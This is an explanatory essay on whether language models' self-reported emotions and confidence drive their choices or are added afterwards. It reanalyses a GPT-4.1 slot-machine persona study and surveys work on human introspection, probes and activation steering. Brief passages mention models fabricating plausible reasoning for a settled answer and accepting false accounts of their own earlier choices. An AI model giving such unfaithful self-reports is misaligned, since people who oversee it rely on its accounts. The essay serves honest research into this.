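# Reported emotion and confidence in language models: causes of decisions or labels added afterwards

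## What does it mean for a reported emotion or confidence score to come after the choice?

Developers increasingly use large language models, which are programs that produce text, to make choices such as which answer to give, whether to buy, or when to hand a case to a person. A developer can ask the model to attach a self-report to each choice, meaning a description of its own state such as an emotion word or a confidence score from 0 to 100. It isn't obvious whether a self-report influences the choice, reveals something about how the model reached it, or is just suitable wording for a choice that was already settled.

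A language model playing a simulated slot machine chooses each round whether to bet or walk away. In one round, it might reply with STOP, confidence 65, and CAUTIOUS. This reply is invented, but it follows the format that Dubedy (2026) used with OpenAI's GPT-4.1 in *Persona-Conditioned Risk Behavior in Large Language Models*. Dubedy describes such emotion labels as "post-hoc annotations rather than decision drivers", whereas most readers will assume that the model stopped because it was cautious and that it was fairly sure of its choice. "Post-hoc" can mean several things, and evidence for one meaning is easily mistaken for evidence for the others.

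None of this depends on whether GPT-4.1 feels anything. A fuel gauge feels nothing, but one can still ask whether its needle tracks the fuel, or whether pushing the needle to zero would stop the car. Similarly, *Self-Interpretability* (Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues, 2025) uses "introspection" to mean a model's informational access to its own operations, leaving aside conscious awareness.

### One token at a time

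A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (Shkolnikov, 2026) describes how a standard model produces each one. The tokens so far determine the model's internal state, which determines a score for every possible next token. A selection rule then picks either the top-scoring token or a random one, with higher-scoring tokens more likely to be drawn. The new token is added to the text, and the process repeats. Each token can therefore depend on earlier tokens but not on later ones. If a model writes STOP and then CAUTIOUS, the word CAUTIOUS cannot have affected the choice of STOP.

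The order of the items therefore matters, and the developer often sets it. Programs commonly ask for replies in JSON, a plain-text format made of named fields. In a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *Structured output JSON reorder in playground*, a user quotes the company's documentation, according to which the Structured Outputs feature returns fields in the order the developer listed them. If the developer lists the emotion field above the decision field, the emotion comes first. Dubedy names the decision first when listing the fields, so GPT-4.1 probably wrote STOP before CAUTIOUS, but this is not certain because Dubedy prints neither the template nor a raw reply.

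Before producing each token, though, the model computes long lists of numbers, called activations, layer by layer. These can relate to words well beyond that token. TIME's *How This Tool Could Decode AI’s Inner Mysteries* describes a case that researchers at the AI company Anthropic found in their model Claude. Claude was writing a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". Before it wrote any of the second line, its activations already pointed to "rabbit" as the rhyme. The order of the written words is therefore a poor guide to the order of the computation behind them. STOP may be largely determined before the word appears, and so may whatever later leads to CAUTIOUS.

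A model does not always have a fixed answer before it is asked for one. Shkolnikov gives an example in which a user tells a model to choose a secret number from 1 to 10 and reply only DONE. A few turns later the user asks for the number, and the model answers 7. If the game is repeated many times, with the model always taking its top-scoring token until the last reply and sampling at random only there, every run has the same internal state up to the final question. The answers can still differ, so no run can have held its own number in advance. The question also adds tokens, and the model produces its answer from the state after them. An emotion label could likewise arise only because the model was asked for an emotion.

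### Timing, causation and information

Three claims hide inside "post-hoc".

- Timing: the model writes the report after the choice.
- Causation: the report had no effect on the choice. Had someone swapped CAUTIOUS for CURIOUS, or deleted it, STOP would have come out just as often.
- Information: the report carries no information about what produced the choice. Someone who reads it can guess at the origins of STOP no better than someone who sees only the prompt and the decision.

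If a model reports an emotion or confidence score after making a choice that it cannot revise, the written report had no effect on that choice, because later words cannot affect earlier ones. But the state that the report describes, such as a pattern in the activations that deserves the name "caution", could have been there earlier and could have pushed the model towards STOP.

The link also covers only that one choice, and a slot machine game has many rounds. If the program running the game feeds earlier replies back to the model, a label that came too late to affect round three may well influence round four. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind* (2025) describes models that tended to stick with a first answer when they could see it in a second prompt. When the experimenters told the model that the visible answer came from a different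 model, the tendency vanished or nearly vanished. That experiment tested answers rather than emotion labels, but both reach the model the same way, as text in a later prompt.

A report can also come before the choice and have no effect on it. Suppose the prompt tells the model to play a rich man who wants to protect his fortune, and the model writes CAUTIOUS and then STOP. That instruction may have been enough to produce both words. If CAUTIOUS is replaced with CURIOUS before the model continues, it may still write STOP every time.

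Suppose a model writes CAUTIOUS before its decision in every round. The label might make the model more likely to stop each time. But because the label never varies, it can't explain why the model played in round three and stopped in round four, and this would be true wherever the label appeared in the reply.

A report can also carry information about a choice without having influenced it. Plunkett and colleagues trained GPT-4o on the choices of 100 invented characters, each buying one kind of thing, such as condos or refrigerators. Each character weighed five attributes, such as ceiling height, by random amounts between −100 and +100. The training examples showed the choices but not the weights. The researchers then estimated from the model's new choices how much weight it gave each attribute, and asked it in separate conversations how much weight it was giving them. The reported weights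 correlated 0.54 with the estimated ones. For the original GPT-4o, without this training, the correlation was 0.10 on the same questions, so general knowledge about what people like in a condo doesn't explain the result. Because the reports and choices came from separate conversations, the reports could not have influenced the choices. The reports were still substantially informative, though a correlation of 0.54 leaves most of the variation unexplained.

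A post-hoc label differs from a post-hoc rationalisation, though people often use the terms interchangeably. A post-hoc label is a self-report that the model produces after the choice is fixed, so it had no effect on the choice. It can still be accurate, as Dubedy grants. A post-hoc rationalisation is a plausible account of a choice that does not describe what produced it. Anthropic raises this worry about Claude's step-by-step reasoning, asking whether the model is sometimes "fabricating a plausible argument for a foregone conclusion". Showing that a self-report is a post-hoc label does not show that it is a rationalisation.

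The timing of the report matters most for confidence scores. A pupil might finish twenty long divisions and then mark the ones that felt shaky. The marks come too late to change any answer, but they are informative if the marked answers turn out wrong more often than the rest. Similarly, when a language model writes "confidence 65" after STOP, the tokens of the score can draw on activations from earlier in the text, including those that led to the decision. But a teacher watching the pupil could also mark the shaky divisions, perhaps more accurately. A score can therefore be a good guide to whether an answer is right without containing any information about how the answer was reached.

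### People explaining their own choices

Psychologists had already found this problem in people. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes a mock consumer survey in which 52 passersby looked at four pairs of nylon stockings, said which was the best quality, and explained why. The pairs were identical. People preferred the right-most pair over the left-most by almost four to one, but nobody mentioned position as a reason. When the interviewer asked whether position had affected their choice, nearly everyone said it hadn't.

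Nisbett and Wilson argue that people asked for their reasons judge what would be a plausible cause, rather than consulting a memory of how they decided. Knit and weave are plausible reasons for liking stockings, but a place on the table isn't. Plausible causes are often the real ones, so such reports will sometimes be right. Nisbett and Wilson therefore credit people with awareness only if their reports are more accurate than the guesses of an outsider who has only heard the situation described.

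In one experiment, women read a job applicant's file in which the experimenters had varied five details, rated the applicant, and then said how each detail had influenced their ratings. For ratings of intelligence, their reports correlated 0.94 with the details' actual effects. Outsiders who had never seen the file estimated those effects with a correlation of 0.98, so the women's accuracy isn't good evidence of self-knowledge. For ratings of how much they liked the applicant, the women's correlation was −0.31, and the outsiders did about as badly.

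Nisbett and Wilson acknowledge that shoppers in the stocking study may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) raises a more basic objection, arguing that sceptics have confused the psychological causes of a decision process with the process itself, which is the proper target of introspection. On that view, a shopper could fail to notice the influence of position and still describe the decision process correctly.

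Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome in a simple decision task*, asked people to explain choices they had not made. They showed 120 participants pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which was more attractive. On three of the fifteen trials, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the rejected photograph as if it were the chosen one. Participants noticed the swap at the time on 13% of these trials, or on at most 26% if every later sign of detection is counted. On the rest, they gave reasons with as much detail, emotion and certainty as for their real choices. Some cited features that only the face they were handed had, which cannot have been why they chose the other one, but a few gave reasons that fitted only the face they had originally picked. The researchers named the effect choice blindness.

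Johansson told the British Psychological Society's Digest that interviews afterwards had ruled out a simple reluctance to speak up. Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025) question this in *Restoring sight in choice blindness*. Their participants, who saw colour photographs on a screen, later picked out 83% of the swaps they had let pass, and their pupils had widened at those swaps. Many had evidently noticed and kept quiet, some because they thought the swap was part of the experiment. Participants also objected immediately to 56% of swaps, far more than in the 2005 study, so the two set-ups are not equivalent, and the newer result limits the older one more than it overturns it.

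The same trick works on some language models. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) had fifteen models pick the better of two texts, then told them they had picked the other one. Nine almost always objected, accepting the false account in at most 1.5% of trials. The other six accepted it in 4% to 33%. Models seem to do better than people here, but unlike people, they still have their earlier reply in front of them. When Wu had the models state only their choice, without reasoning, acceptance rose significantly in four of the fifteen, and from 1.5% to 51.7% in one of them, DeepSeek-R1. Six models still objected almost every time. A model that objects may simply be rereading its earlier reply, which requires no access to whatever produced the choice.

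Even after making a choice, people can report what influenced it more accurately than outsiders can infer it, at least under favourable conditions. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) had people make 100 choices between homes that differed on nine attributes and afterwards say how much each attribute had counted. The average correlation between these reports and the weights implied by their choices was 0.80 in one study and 0.86 in another. Outsiders who saw the same choices, and earned money for accuracy, did clearly worse. Morris and colleagues also cite earlier findings that people's confidence in a choice often tracks how good the choice was.

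### Looking behind the words

Suppose a developer collects a thousand slot-machine rounds and finds CAUTIOUS next to STOP far more often than chance would predict. The pattern could come from a confounder, a third factor that influences both words, even if changing one word would never change the other. In Dubedy's experiment, the obvious candidate is the persona, the character that the prompt assigns to the model. An instruction to preserve wealth can push the model towards STOP and, separately, towards CAUTIOUS.

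Comparing a model's reports with its stated decisions can't show whether the reported emotion or confidence influenced the choice or was added afterwards, so researchers also look at the model's activations. A probe is a simple classifier that reads some property from them. The activations at one point in the text form a list of numbers *h*. The probe multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results to get a score *w·h*, and predicts that the model is about to stop if the score is high enough. Researchers fit the weights on rounds where they know whether the model stopped, then test them on new rounds. If the probe predicts well at a point before the model has written its decision, the activations there already contained information about the decision. The model may not have used that information, because the probe may have picked up the persona or some by-product that plays no part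 in the choice.

Activation steering tests whether a model uses information in its activations by changing them. The researcher takes a direction *v* in the activations, such as one that separates cautious text from reckless text, and adds a multiple of it while the model runs. This changes *h* to *h + αv*, where *α* sets the size of the change. If the model then chooses STOP more often, adding *v* affects the choice. A large *α* can force the model into a state that no ordinary prompt would produce, so its size matters when interpreting the result. Shkolnikov cites work with both methods as the kind of evidence that can distinguish an internal representation from a report the model generates later. Even a clean steering result doesn't explain the label. The label could be correct by luck if a direction for caution caused the choice but the word CAUTIOUS came from the persona.

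## Does the co-occurrence of emotion and strategy labels show that the emotions are post-hoc?

Dubedy argues that GPT-4.1's emotion labels are annotations added after the decision, mostly from a count of which labels appeared together. In every round the model named an emotion and a strategy, and some pairings were much more common than expected by chance. Other pairings looked contradictory, such as a cautious emotion with a risk-seeking strategy. Dubedy inferred from these contradictions that the model chooses a strategy first and then picks an emotion that sounds right. A co-occurrence test can show that two labels go together, but inferring which came first requires further assumptions, and the ones needed here are poorly supported.

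### The slot-machine experiment

GPT-4.1 played a simulated slot machine in sessions of up to 50 rounds. In each round it either chose an amount to bet or ended the session. Each of the three machines paid double the bet on a win. The chance of winning was 50% on the Fair machine and 35% on the Biased Low machine. On the Streak machine, it started at 40% and rose by five percentage points after each loss, up to 80%. The model saw the outcome of each bet but wasn't told the odds.

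The prompt also gave the model one of three personas. The Rich persona had $10,000 and the goal "Preserve wealth and avoid unnecessary risk." The Middle persona had $500 and aimed for steady growth with managed risk. The Poor persona had $50 and the goal "Take calculated risks to improve your financial situation." Dubedy ran 50 sessions for each of the nine combinations of persona and machine, for a total of 6,950 rounds.

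In each round, the model returned one JSON reply, starting with its decision (PLAY or STOP), its bet, and numerical scores for risk, confidence, fairness, expected reward and uncertainty. It then reported one emotion from a fixed list (CURIOUS, CAUTIOUS, CONFIDENT, FRUSTRATED or ANALYTICAL) and one strategy from another (RISK_SEEKING, RISK_AVERSE, RISK_NEUTRAL or EXPLORATION). The reply ended with a verdict on whether the machine was fair and a short summary of the model's reasoning.

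Sessions lasted 1.1 rounds on average for the Rich persona, 7.8 for Middle and 37.4 for Poor, so Poor supplied 5,609 of the 6,950 rounds, Middle 1,175 and Rich 166. Dubedy doesn't say how often each persona chose STOP, but the number of rounds in the analysis of bets implies about 150 stops for Rich, 149 for Middle and 5 for Poor. At least half of the Poor sessions ran to the 50-round limit, and most of the others presumably ended when the money ran out.

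The emotion and strategy labels showed the same split between personas. The Rich persona was CAUTIOUS in about 100% of rounds and the Middle persona in about 82%, and both were almost always RISK_AVERSE. The Poor persona was CURIOUS in about 80% of rounds and CAUTIOUS in about 15%, and it was RISK_SEEKING in about 85%.

### What the chi-square result measures

To test whether emotions and strategies go together, one draws up a table with a row for each emotion and a column for each strategy, and counts the rounds in each cell. If the two labels had nothing to do with each other, each cell should hold roughly

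*E* = (row total × column total) / *n*,

where *n* is the number of rounds. Chi-square, written χ², adds up (*O* − *E*)²/*E* over all the cells, where *O* is the count actually observed. With five emotions and four strategies the test has (5 − 1) × (4 − 1) = 12 degrees of freedom, which is how many cells can vary freely once the row and column totals are fixed. Dubedy obtained a chi-square of 3,205.4. For 12 degrees of freedom, anything above about 33 would turn up by chance less than once in a thousand tries, provided the rounds are independent.

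A large chi-square doesn't have to mean a strong association, because the figure grows with the amount of data. Doubling every count in the table doubles it. Cramér's V corrects for this. Some algebra turns the definition above into

χ² = *n* × (Σ *O*²/(row total × column total) − 1).

Suppose that each emotion always came with a single strategy, and that all four strategies occurred. The sum would then equal the number of strategies, 4, so chi-square would be 3*n*, which is as high as it can go in a table of this shape. Cramér's V is the square root of the observed chi-square divided by that maximum:

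V = √(3,205.4 / (6,950 × 3)) = √0.154 ≈ 0.39.

Cramér's V runs from 0 for no association to 1 for the strongest possible, and Dubedy classes 0.39 as large. Swapping the rows and columns doesn't change V, so it can't show whether a model picks its strategy to suit its emotion or the reverse.

Dubedy grants that the association between emotion and strategy labels would fit either a causal or a post-hoc relationship. The argument for post-hoc labels comes from one cell of the table. When the Poor persona played the Biased Low machine, the model wrote CAUTIOUS together with RISK_SEEKING in 302 rounds. Dubedy reasons that this cell should be nearly empty if caution caused risk aversion. So the model probably decides based on the persona and the history of the game, then adds an emotion that fits.

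### How a persona alone can link the labels

At least four causal arrangements would produce an association between the labels:

- The emotion influences the strategy.
- The strategy influences the emotion.
- The persona influences both, and neither influences the other.
- Some mixture of these is at work.

Knowing that one label makes the other more likely doesn't help to choose among the possible causal explanations. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Probabilistic Causation* (1997) points out, if A makes B more likely, then B makes A more likely. In the entry's standard example of a confounder, a fall in air pressure lowers the mercury in a barometer and brings on a storm. Among days with the same air pressure, the barometer reading would make no difference to the chance of a storm.

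GPT-4.1's persona might be a common cause of the emotion and strategy labels. To estimate how much co-occurrence the persona alone would produce, we can take Dubedy's rounded rates and assume that the two labels are independent within each persona. The Poor persona would then be both CAUTIOUS and RISK_SEEKING in 15% × 85% of its rounds, or about 715 rounds.

| Persona | Rounds | CAUTIOUS | RISK_SEEKING | Both, if unrelated within the persona |
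|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rich | 166 | 166 | 0 | 0 |
| Middle | 1,175 | 964 | 0 | 0 |
| Poor | 5,609 | 841 | 4,768 | 715 |
| All | 6,950 | 1,971 | 4,768 | 715 |

Look only at the bottom row and caution seems to hold risk-taking back powerfully. Of the 1,971 cautious rounds, 36% are risk-seeking. Of the other 4,979 rounds, 81% are. The correlation between the two labels is

(0.103 − 0.284 × 0.686) / 0.209 ≈ −0.44,

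where 0.103 is the share of rounds with both labels, 0.284 and 0.686 are the shares with each one, and 0.209 is the product of their standard deviations. Yet the example contains no link between caution and risk-seeking in any persona. The whole correlation comes from pooling a small group of rounds that are mostly cautious and never risk-seeking with a large group that are seldom cautious and usually risk-seeking.

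The 0.44 isn't directly comparable with Dubedy's 0.39 because it comes from a two-by-two table rather than the full one. The calculation can't be repeated exactly for the full table because the published rates don't show which strategies filled the Poor persona's remaining 15% of rounds or how the rarer emotions were divided. Depending on how those gaps are filled, personas alone would give a V between about 0.27 and 0.41. The reported 0.39 is inside that range, so the association could exist even if the emotion and strategy labels were unrelated within each persona.

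The obvious remedy is to stratify by persona, making a separate table for each one and testing for an association within it. Dubedy reports only the pooled test for emotion and strategy. The existing data could also be split by machine, since a losing machine might make a model both more cautious and less inclined to seek risk. A standard method such as the Cochran–Mantel–Haenszel test can then combine the tables into one result. If the association disappeared, there would be little reason to think that either label influenced the other. If it remained, either label could have influenced the other, or both could have a shared cause that varies within a persona, such as a run of losses.

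### The 302 cautious, risk-seeking rounds

The count of 302 apparent contradictions means little without the total number of rounds and the frequency of each label. The Poor persona played about 1,870 rounds per machine on average. At its usual rates of 15% and 85% for the two labels, about 240 of those rounds would carry both even if the labels were unrelated.

The same 302 rounds could occur whether caution went with more risk-seeking or with less. In an invented example with 1,800 rounds in the condition, 400 might be cautious. The 302 would then be about 76% of the cautious rounds, and if the other rounds were risk-seeking 95% of the time, caution would go with less risk-seeking. If only 320 were cautious, the 302 would be 94% of them, and if the other rounds were risk-seeking 80% of the time, caution would go with more risk-seeking. The real totals would settle which way the association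 ran in that condition, but Dubedy doesn't give them.

Caution could also reduce risk-seeking without leaving the cell for cautious, risk-seeking rounds nearly empty. On the probabilistic view described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a cause only has to change the chance of its effect. Smoking, for example, causes lung cancer although many smokers never get it. Here, a prompt with instructions to take risks was pushing the model strongly the other way. Caution could have prevented risk-seeking in a quarter of the rounds where it appeared and still left hundreds of cautious, risk-seeking rounds.

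The pairing also may not be a contradiction. The Poor persona was told to take *calculated* risks, and someone following that instruction closely might well be careful about how they gamble. Dubedy also notes that a risk-seeker can be cautious if the caution describes their approach. But if so, the 302 rounds can't also serve as evidence that the emotion didn't match the strategy.

The overlap does show that the emotion label alone doesn't determine the strategy. CAUTIOUS nearly always came with RISK_AVERSE when GPT-4.1 played the Middle persona, but it came with RISK_SEEKING hundreds of times when the model played the Poor persona. So the persona must affect the strategy label by some route other than the word CAUTIOUS. Caution could still have some effect of its own.

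Dubedy also proposes an index for comparing models. One part of it, "Emotion-Decision Decoupling", is the share of cautious rounds that were also risk-seeking, and GPT-4.1 scores 0.61. That can't be the share across all personas, because almost all the risk-seeking rounds belonged to the Poor persona, which accounted for only about 841 of the 1,971 cautious rounds. Even if all of those had been risk-seeking, the share would be about 0.43. The score is consistent with the other rates only if it was calculated within the Poor persona.

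If the 61% figure covers the Poor persona's cautious rounds on all three machines, the model wrote RISK_SEEKING in about 513 of those 841 rounds. It wrote RISK_SEEKING in about 85% of the persona's rounds overall, or about 4,768 rounds. The remaining 4,255 or so were therefore among the persona's non-cautious rounds, which also number 4,768, giving a rate of 89%. This is a reconstruction from rounded figures, so the exact gap between 61% and 89% could be off by several points. The direction is more certain, because if the average is 85% and the cautious rounds are at 61%, the other rounds have to be above 85%.

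That is the pattern one would expect if caution reduced risk-taking without eliminating it, so a number that Dubedy offers as a measure of decoupling may well be a sign of coupling. But it doesn't show that caution was the cause. By the same counts, the model would have written CAUTIOUS in about 11% of risk-seeking rounds and 39% of the others, as one would expect if the strategy shaped the emotion. A few bad spins could also produce this pattern by pushing both labels in the same direction. And 0.61 might come from the Biased Low machine alone, where the model's usual rate of risk-seeking could have been below 85%, which would make the comparison unfair.

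### Risk scores, bets and stopping

Dubedy makes a similar argument from the risk scores. The scores run from 0 to 100 and averaged 17.5 for the Rich persona, 40.2 for Middle and 63.4 for Poor. With all rounds pooled, higher risk scores went with smaller bets, with a Spearman correlation of −0.67. (Spearman's method correlates the ranks of the values instead of the values themselves.) This time Dubedy also splits the rounds by persona, which gives correlations of +0.07 for Middle and −0.41 for Poor. Much of the pooled correlation arises because the Poor persona reported high risk and bet about $7 a round, while the Middle persona reported moderate risk and bet about $22.

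The correlation of −0.41 between risk score and bet size within the Poor persona doesn't show that the model's account of risk and its betting "do not align", although Dubedy presents it that way. Dubedy also writes that a model using its risk score to set its bets might respond to a higher score by betting more, if it tolerated risk well, or less, to protect itself. A negative correlation is consistent with the second response.

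Dubedy correlates the risk score with the bet in dollars, but this doesn't show that the score set the bet. The Poor persona's balance changed as it played, and a shrinking balance could raise the risk score and lower the bet without the two affecting each other. The correlation therefore can't distinguish a model that is betting more cautiously from one that is running out of money. A model could also bet fewer dollars and still stake a larger share of its balance, since a $5 bet is 10% of a $50 balance but 25% of a $20 one.

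Lee, Shin and colleagues (2025) took more care over this in their slot-machine study, *Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?* They measured bets as a share of the current balance. Before analyzing the activations of two open models, Gemma-2-9B and LLaMA-3.1-8B, they removed the variation that the balance and round number could predict. The activations at the moment of decision still accounted for about 17% of the remaining variation in how aggressively Gemma bet, and about 11% for LLaMA.

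Lee and colleagues found that even with this cleaner association, pushing the activations along the direction that predicted aggressive betting didn't change the bets. They then built a different direction from the difference between rounds in which the model had bet boldly for its situation and rounds in which it had bet timidly. Adding that direction raised the bets in both models, and removing it lowered them. So a signal can predict a choice, even after sensible controls, and have no detectable influence on it. If that can happen with activations, a correlation between two written outputs is even weaker evidence that one influences the other.

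Pooling the personas also seems to have misled Dubedy about when the model stops. The average risk score was 59.2 when the model played and 39.9 when it stopped. The paper interprets the lower figure as a considered withdrawal, in which the model leaves because the odds look poor and not because risk is at its highest. But about half of all stops came from the Rich persona, whose risk scores were very low throughout, and nearly all the play came from the other two. If risk scores were unrelated to stopping within each persona, the average would be about 60 when playing and 29 when stopping, so the actual average at a stop was about ten points higher than expected.

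In the Middle persona, GPT-4.1 reported much more risk when it stopped than when it kept playing, the opposite of the pooled pattern (an example of Simpson's paradox). The Rich persona's risk scores total only about 2,900 points across all its rounds, and the five or so Poor stops could have added at most 500. To bring the overall average for stops up to 39.9, the Middle persona's 149 stops must have averaged at least 58, which means its average when it kept playing was at most 38. These figures depend on the stop counts worked out earlier, but those counts reproduce the overall average risk score almost exactly, which suggests they are right.

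For the Middle persona, then, the risk score tends to be high when the model stops, much as a reader taking the score at face value would expect. The score may still have played no part in the decision, since a losing streak could produce both the high score and the stop. But the pattern is hard to reconcile with the idea that these reports are meaningless.

### Strategy is another self-report

The 0.61 is the share of rounds labelled CAUTIOUS in which the model also labelled its strategy RISK_SEEKING. Dubedy describes this as risk-seeking behaviour, but the model wrote both labels about itself in the same reply. Its behaviour was whether it played or stopped and how many dollars it bet. The chi-square test compares the two labels with each other, so it can't show whether either had anything to do with the betting.

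Comparing the emotion labels with what the model did would in some ways support Dubedy's conclusion better. The Poor persona was CAUTIOUS in about 841 rounds and stopped in only about five rounds in total, so it kept playing in more than 99% of its cautious rounds. But with so few stops, there is hardly any variation for an emotion to explain. The Middle persona's 149 stops would be a fairer test, but the paper doesn't break them down by emotion.

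A model's descriptions of its risk-taking can differ greatly from its actual risk-taking. Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, used activation steering on four open models with seven to eight billion parameters. They measured behaviour with a card-turning game and a balloon-pumping game, in which a player can keep going for more reward at the risk of a loss, and collected self-reports with two questionnaires that psychologists use with people. They added the same direction to a model's activations while it answered the questions and while it played.

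Directions built from descriptions of a risk-taking person changed the questionnaire answers in 31 of 40 combinations of method, model and test. In the games, they didn't change behaviour more than random directions could in any of the 40 combinations. Directions built from a model's own choices in a game changed behaviour in all 16 cases but changed the questionnaire answers only weakly. By combining one direction of each sort, Kocielnik and colleagues could get a model to describe itself as more of a risk-taker while taking fewer risks. The questionnaires and games were in separate conversations, and GPT-4.1 may work differently from these much smaller models. Still, the results are a reason not to assume that a model's strategy label describes the strategy it used.

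Putting both labels in one reply creates a further problem, which an earlier study by the same group illustrates. In *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026) asked eleven models about their intentions and then gave them a corresponding task, either in the same conversation or in a new one. They wanted to distinguish two reasons why reports and behaviour might agree. Both might come from something stable in the model, or the model might be acting in line with a report it could still see.

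In a task about giving in to other people's opinions, reports and behaviour correlated 0.47 within a conversation and −0.07 across separate ones, so the agreement depended on the report being visible. For risk-taking in the card game, the correlation was weak in both cases (0.22 and 0.12). Kocielnik and colleagues conclude that agreement within a single conversation doesn't show what caused it. GPT-4.1's emotion and strategy labels were even closer together than the reports and behaviour in those tasks, one field apart in the same reply, so some of their association may exist because writing one label made the next more likely.

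The eleven-model study also tested personas, which are central to Dubedy's design. Giving a model a persona made its self-reports more consistent across conversations but didn't generally bring its behaviour into line with them. An earlier paper, *The Personality Illusion* (2025), ran a related test with personas high in self-regulation, a trait associated with less risk-taking in people. According to the steering study, those models' reports and behaviour still disagreed. A persona can evidently make a model's self-descriptions more consistent without making its behaviour match them. This could partly explain the neat split between GPT-4.1's cautious and curious personas, although its betting also changed dramatically with the persona.

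### Repeated rounds and a fixed order

The chi-square test assumes that the 6,950 rounds are independent, but they came from 450 sessions, and rounds in the same session share a persona, a machine and a run of luck. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) compares this with treating one person's readings of 40 sentences as data from 40 people, which is called pseudoreplication. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) adds that replies within a session also depend on one another as the conversation builds up.

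The workflow paper cites a finding that ignoring such clusters can understate uncertainty by a factor of three or more. A factor of three would mean dividing chi-square by roughly nine, leaving about 356. That is still far above the 33 or so needed, so the association between the labels holds up. Clustering is a bigger problem for the finer detail that the argument depends on. A session could last 50 rounds, so as few as seven of the 50 sessions in that condition could have produced all 302 cautious, risk-seeking rounds. Repeatedly drawing whole sessions at random from the data and recalculating the pattern each time would show how stable it is.

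Dubedy never varied the order of the fields, and no reanalysis can correct for that. If GPT-4.1 wrote them in the order the paper lists, CAUTIOUS came after the decision and the bet, which would make it a post-hoc label for them even if chi-square had been zero. The order counts against Dubedy's account of the strategy label, because the emotion would already have been written when the model chose between RISK_SEEKING and RISK_AVERSE and could have influenced that choice.

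Dubedy is still right to advise against treating GPT-4.1's stated emotion as the reason for its decision on this evidence. But the evidence doesn't show that the emotion was added afterwards either. To test whether an emotion word can affect a choice, researchers have to make the model write the word before choosing, then compare its choices with those it makes when it isn't asked for an emotion.

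## Does asking for an emotion before the choice change the choice?

Let *x* be the model's context before it replies, *e* the emotion it writes and *d* its decision. If the decision comes first, the model draws *d* from p(*d* | *x*), the probability of each decision given that context, and then draws *e* from p(*e* | *d*, *x*). If the emotion comes first, it draws *e* from p(*e* | *x*) and then *d* from p(*d* | *e*, *x*). The written emotion can affect the decision only if it comes first, and even then p(*d* | *e*, *x*) might be the same for every emotion.

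The order need not make a difference. Any single joint distribution over emotions and decisions splits either way:

p(*d* | *x*) p(*e* | *d*, *x*) = p(*e* | *x*) p(*d* | *e*, *x*).

If a model's replies followed a single joint distribution over emotions and decisions, it would choose STOP equally often in both orders. But a language model computes each probability from the text so far, so the two rates can differ. To test whether they do, one can compare p(*d* | *x*), the probability of each decision when the decision comes first, with Σ p(*e* | *x*) p(*d* | *e*, *x*), summed over the emotions, which is its probability when the emotion comes first.

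In either order, an internal state could influence both fields, so CAUTIOUS and STOP might go together across many contexts even if the written word had no effect. Repeating exactly the same context rules out that explanation, because the activations before the first written token are the same every time and the emotion varies only through random sampling. If the CAUTIOUS runs end in STOP more often than the CURIOUS runs, the written word caused the difference. This test works only if the model writes nothing before the emotion. Reasoning models write out their working first, and that working can differ between runs and influence both fields.

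The request for an emotion is also part of *x*, so it can change the decision even if the model writes the emotion last. Comparing replies with and without an emotion field before the decision therefore varies both the request and the text that precedes the decision.

### A game about punishing unfairness

*Outraged AI* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2025) studied a game in which an onlooker can pay to punish someone else's unfairness. One player divides 30 points with a second player, who has to accept the split. The split is either even or favours the divider, by up to 20 points to 10. The onlooker has 10 points and can either accept the split or pay that round's price, between 0 and 9 points, to cut the divider's earnings to zero. Punishing earns the onlooker nothing and doesn't help the second player. In the main study, each onlooker played 60 rounds, one for every combination of six splits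 and ten prices.

In total, 1,159 people and 4,068 model agents made 796,100 decisions. The agents came from four models (GPT-3.5, o3-mini, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1), each playing 1,017 personas copied from real participants. Each persona included the person's age, gender and scores on traits such as sensitivity to injustice. The prompt instructed the model to forget that it was an AI and be this person, so its ratings may well have been guesses at how that person would feel.

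The onlookers rated their feelings after seeing the split and again after choosing. Each time, they rated valence (how pleasant the feeling was) and arousal (how intense it was) from −100 to 100. The models wrote everything on one line, with the first ratings before the choice and the second after it.

Among unfair splits, more negative ratings went with more punishment. Controlling for price, the first valence rating correlated with punishment at −0.73 in o3-mini, −0.62 in DeepSeek-R1 and −0.44 in DeepSeek-V3, but only −0.19 in people and −0.10 in GPT-3.5. Arousal correlated with punishment positively, and about as strongly, from 0.69 in o3-mini down to 0.09 in GPT-3.5.

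But ratings given too late to affect the choice predicted punishment about as well. The change in valence from the first rating to the second correlated 0.72 with punishment in o3-mini and 0.68 in DeepSeek-R1. Part of that correlation comes from the first rating, which is used to calculate the change. The personas may also have contributed to all these correlations, since an agent playing someone who hates injustice may both report worse feelings and punish more.

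### What mediation analysis assumes

Liu and colleagues also used mediation analysis, which divides the effect of unfairness on punishment into a part that passes through the valence rating and a part that doesn't. The analysis first estimates how much the rating changes with the fairness of the split (*a*), then how much punishment changes with the rating when the split is the same (*b*). The product *ab* estimates the part of the effect that passes through the rating.

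For o3-mini, *a* was 0.508 and *b* was −0.154, so *ab* was −0.078. When the second player's share rose by one standard deviation, or about 1.4 points, the chance of punishment fell by 8.1 percentage points, and 7.8 of those seemed to pass through the reported feeling. In people, the rating accounted for 2.8 of 14.6 percentage points. As the price of punishing rose, the part credited to the rating shrank from 3.6 to 2.0 percentage points in people but grew from 3.9 to 11.7 in o3-mini.

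The experimenters set the splits, so *a* is a reasonable estimate of how fairness affects the rating. Because they didn't set the ratings, *b* measures the rating's effect on the choice only if nothing else influences both, and a model's assessment of the split could easily do that.

Suppose the model assesses how unfair a split is, and the assessment drives its rating and its choice separately. Let *F* be the fairness of the split, *Z* anything else that affects the assessment, and *ε* random noise in the rating, all independent of each other. Then take

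- assessment: *U* = *Z* − *F*
- valence: *e* = −*U* + *ε*
- tendency to punish: *d* = *U*

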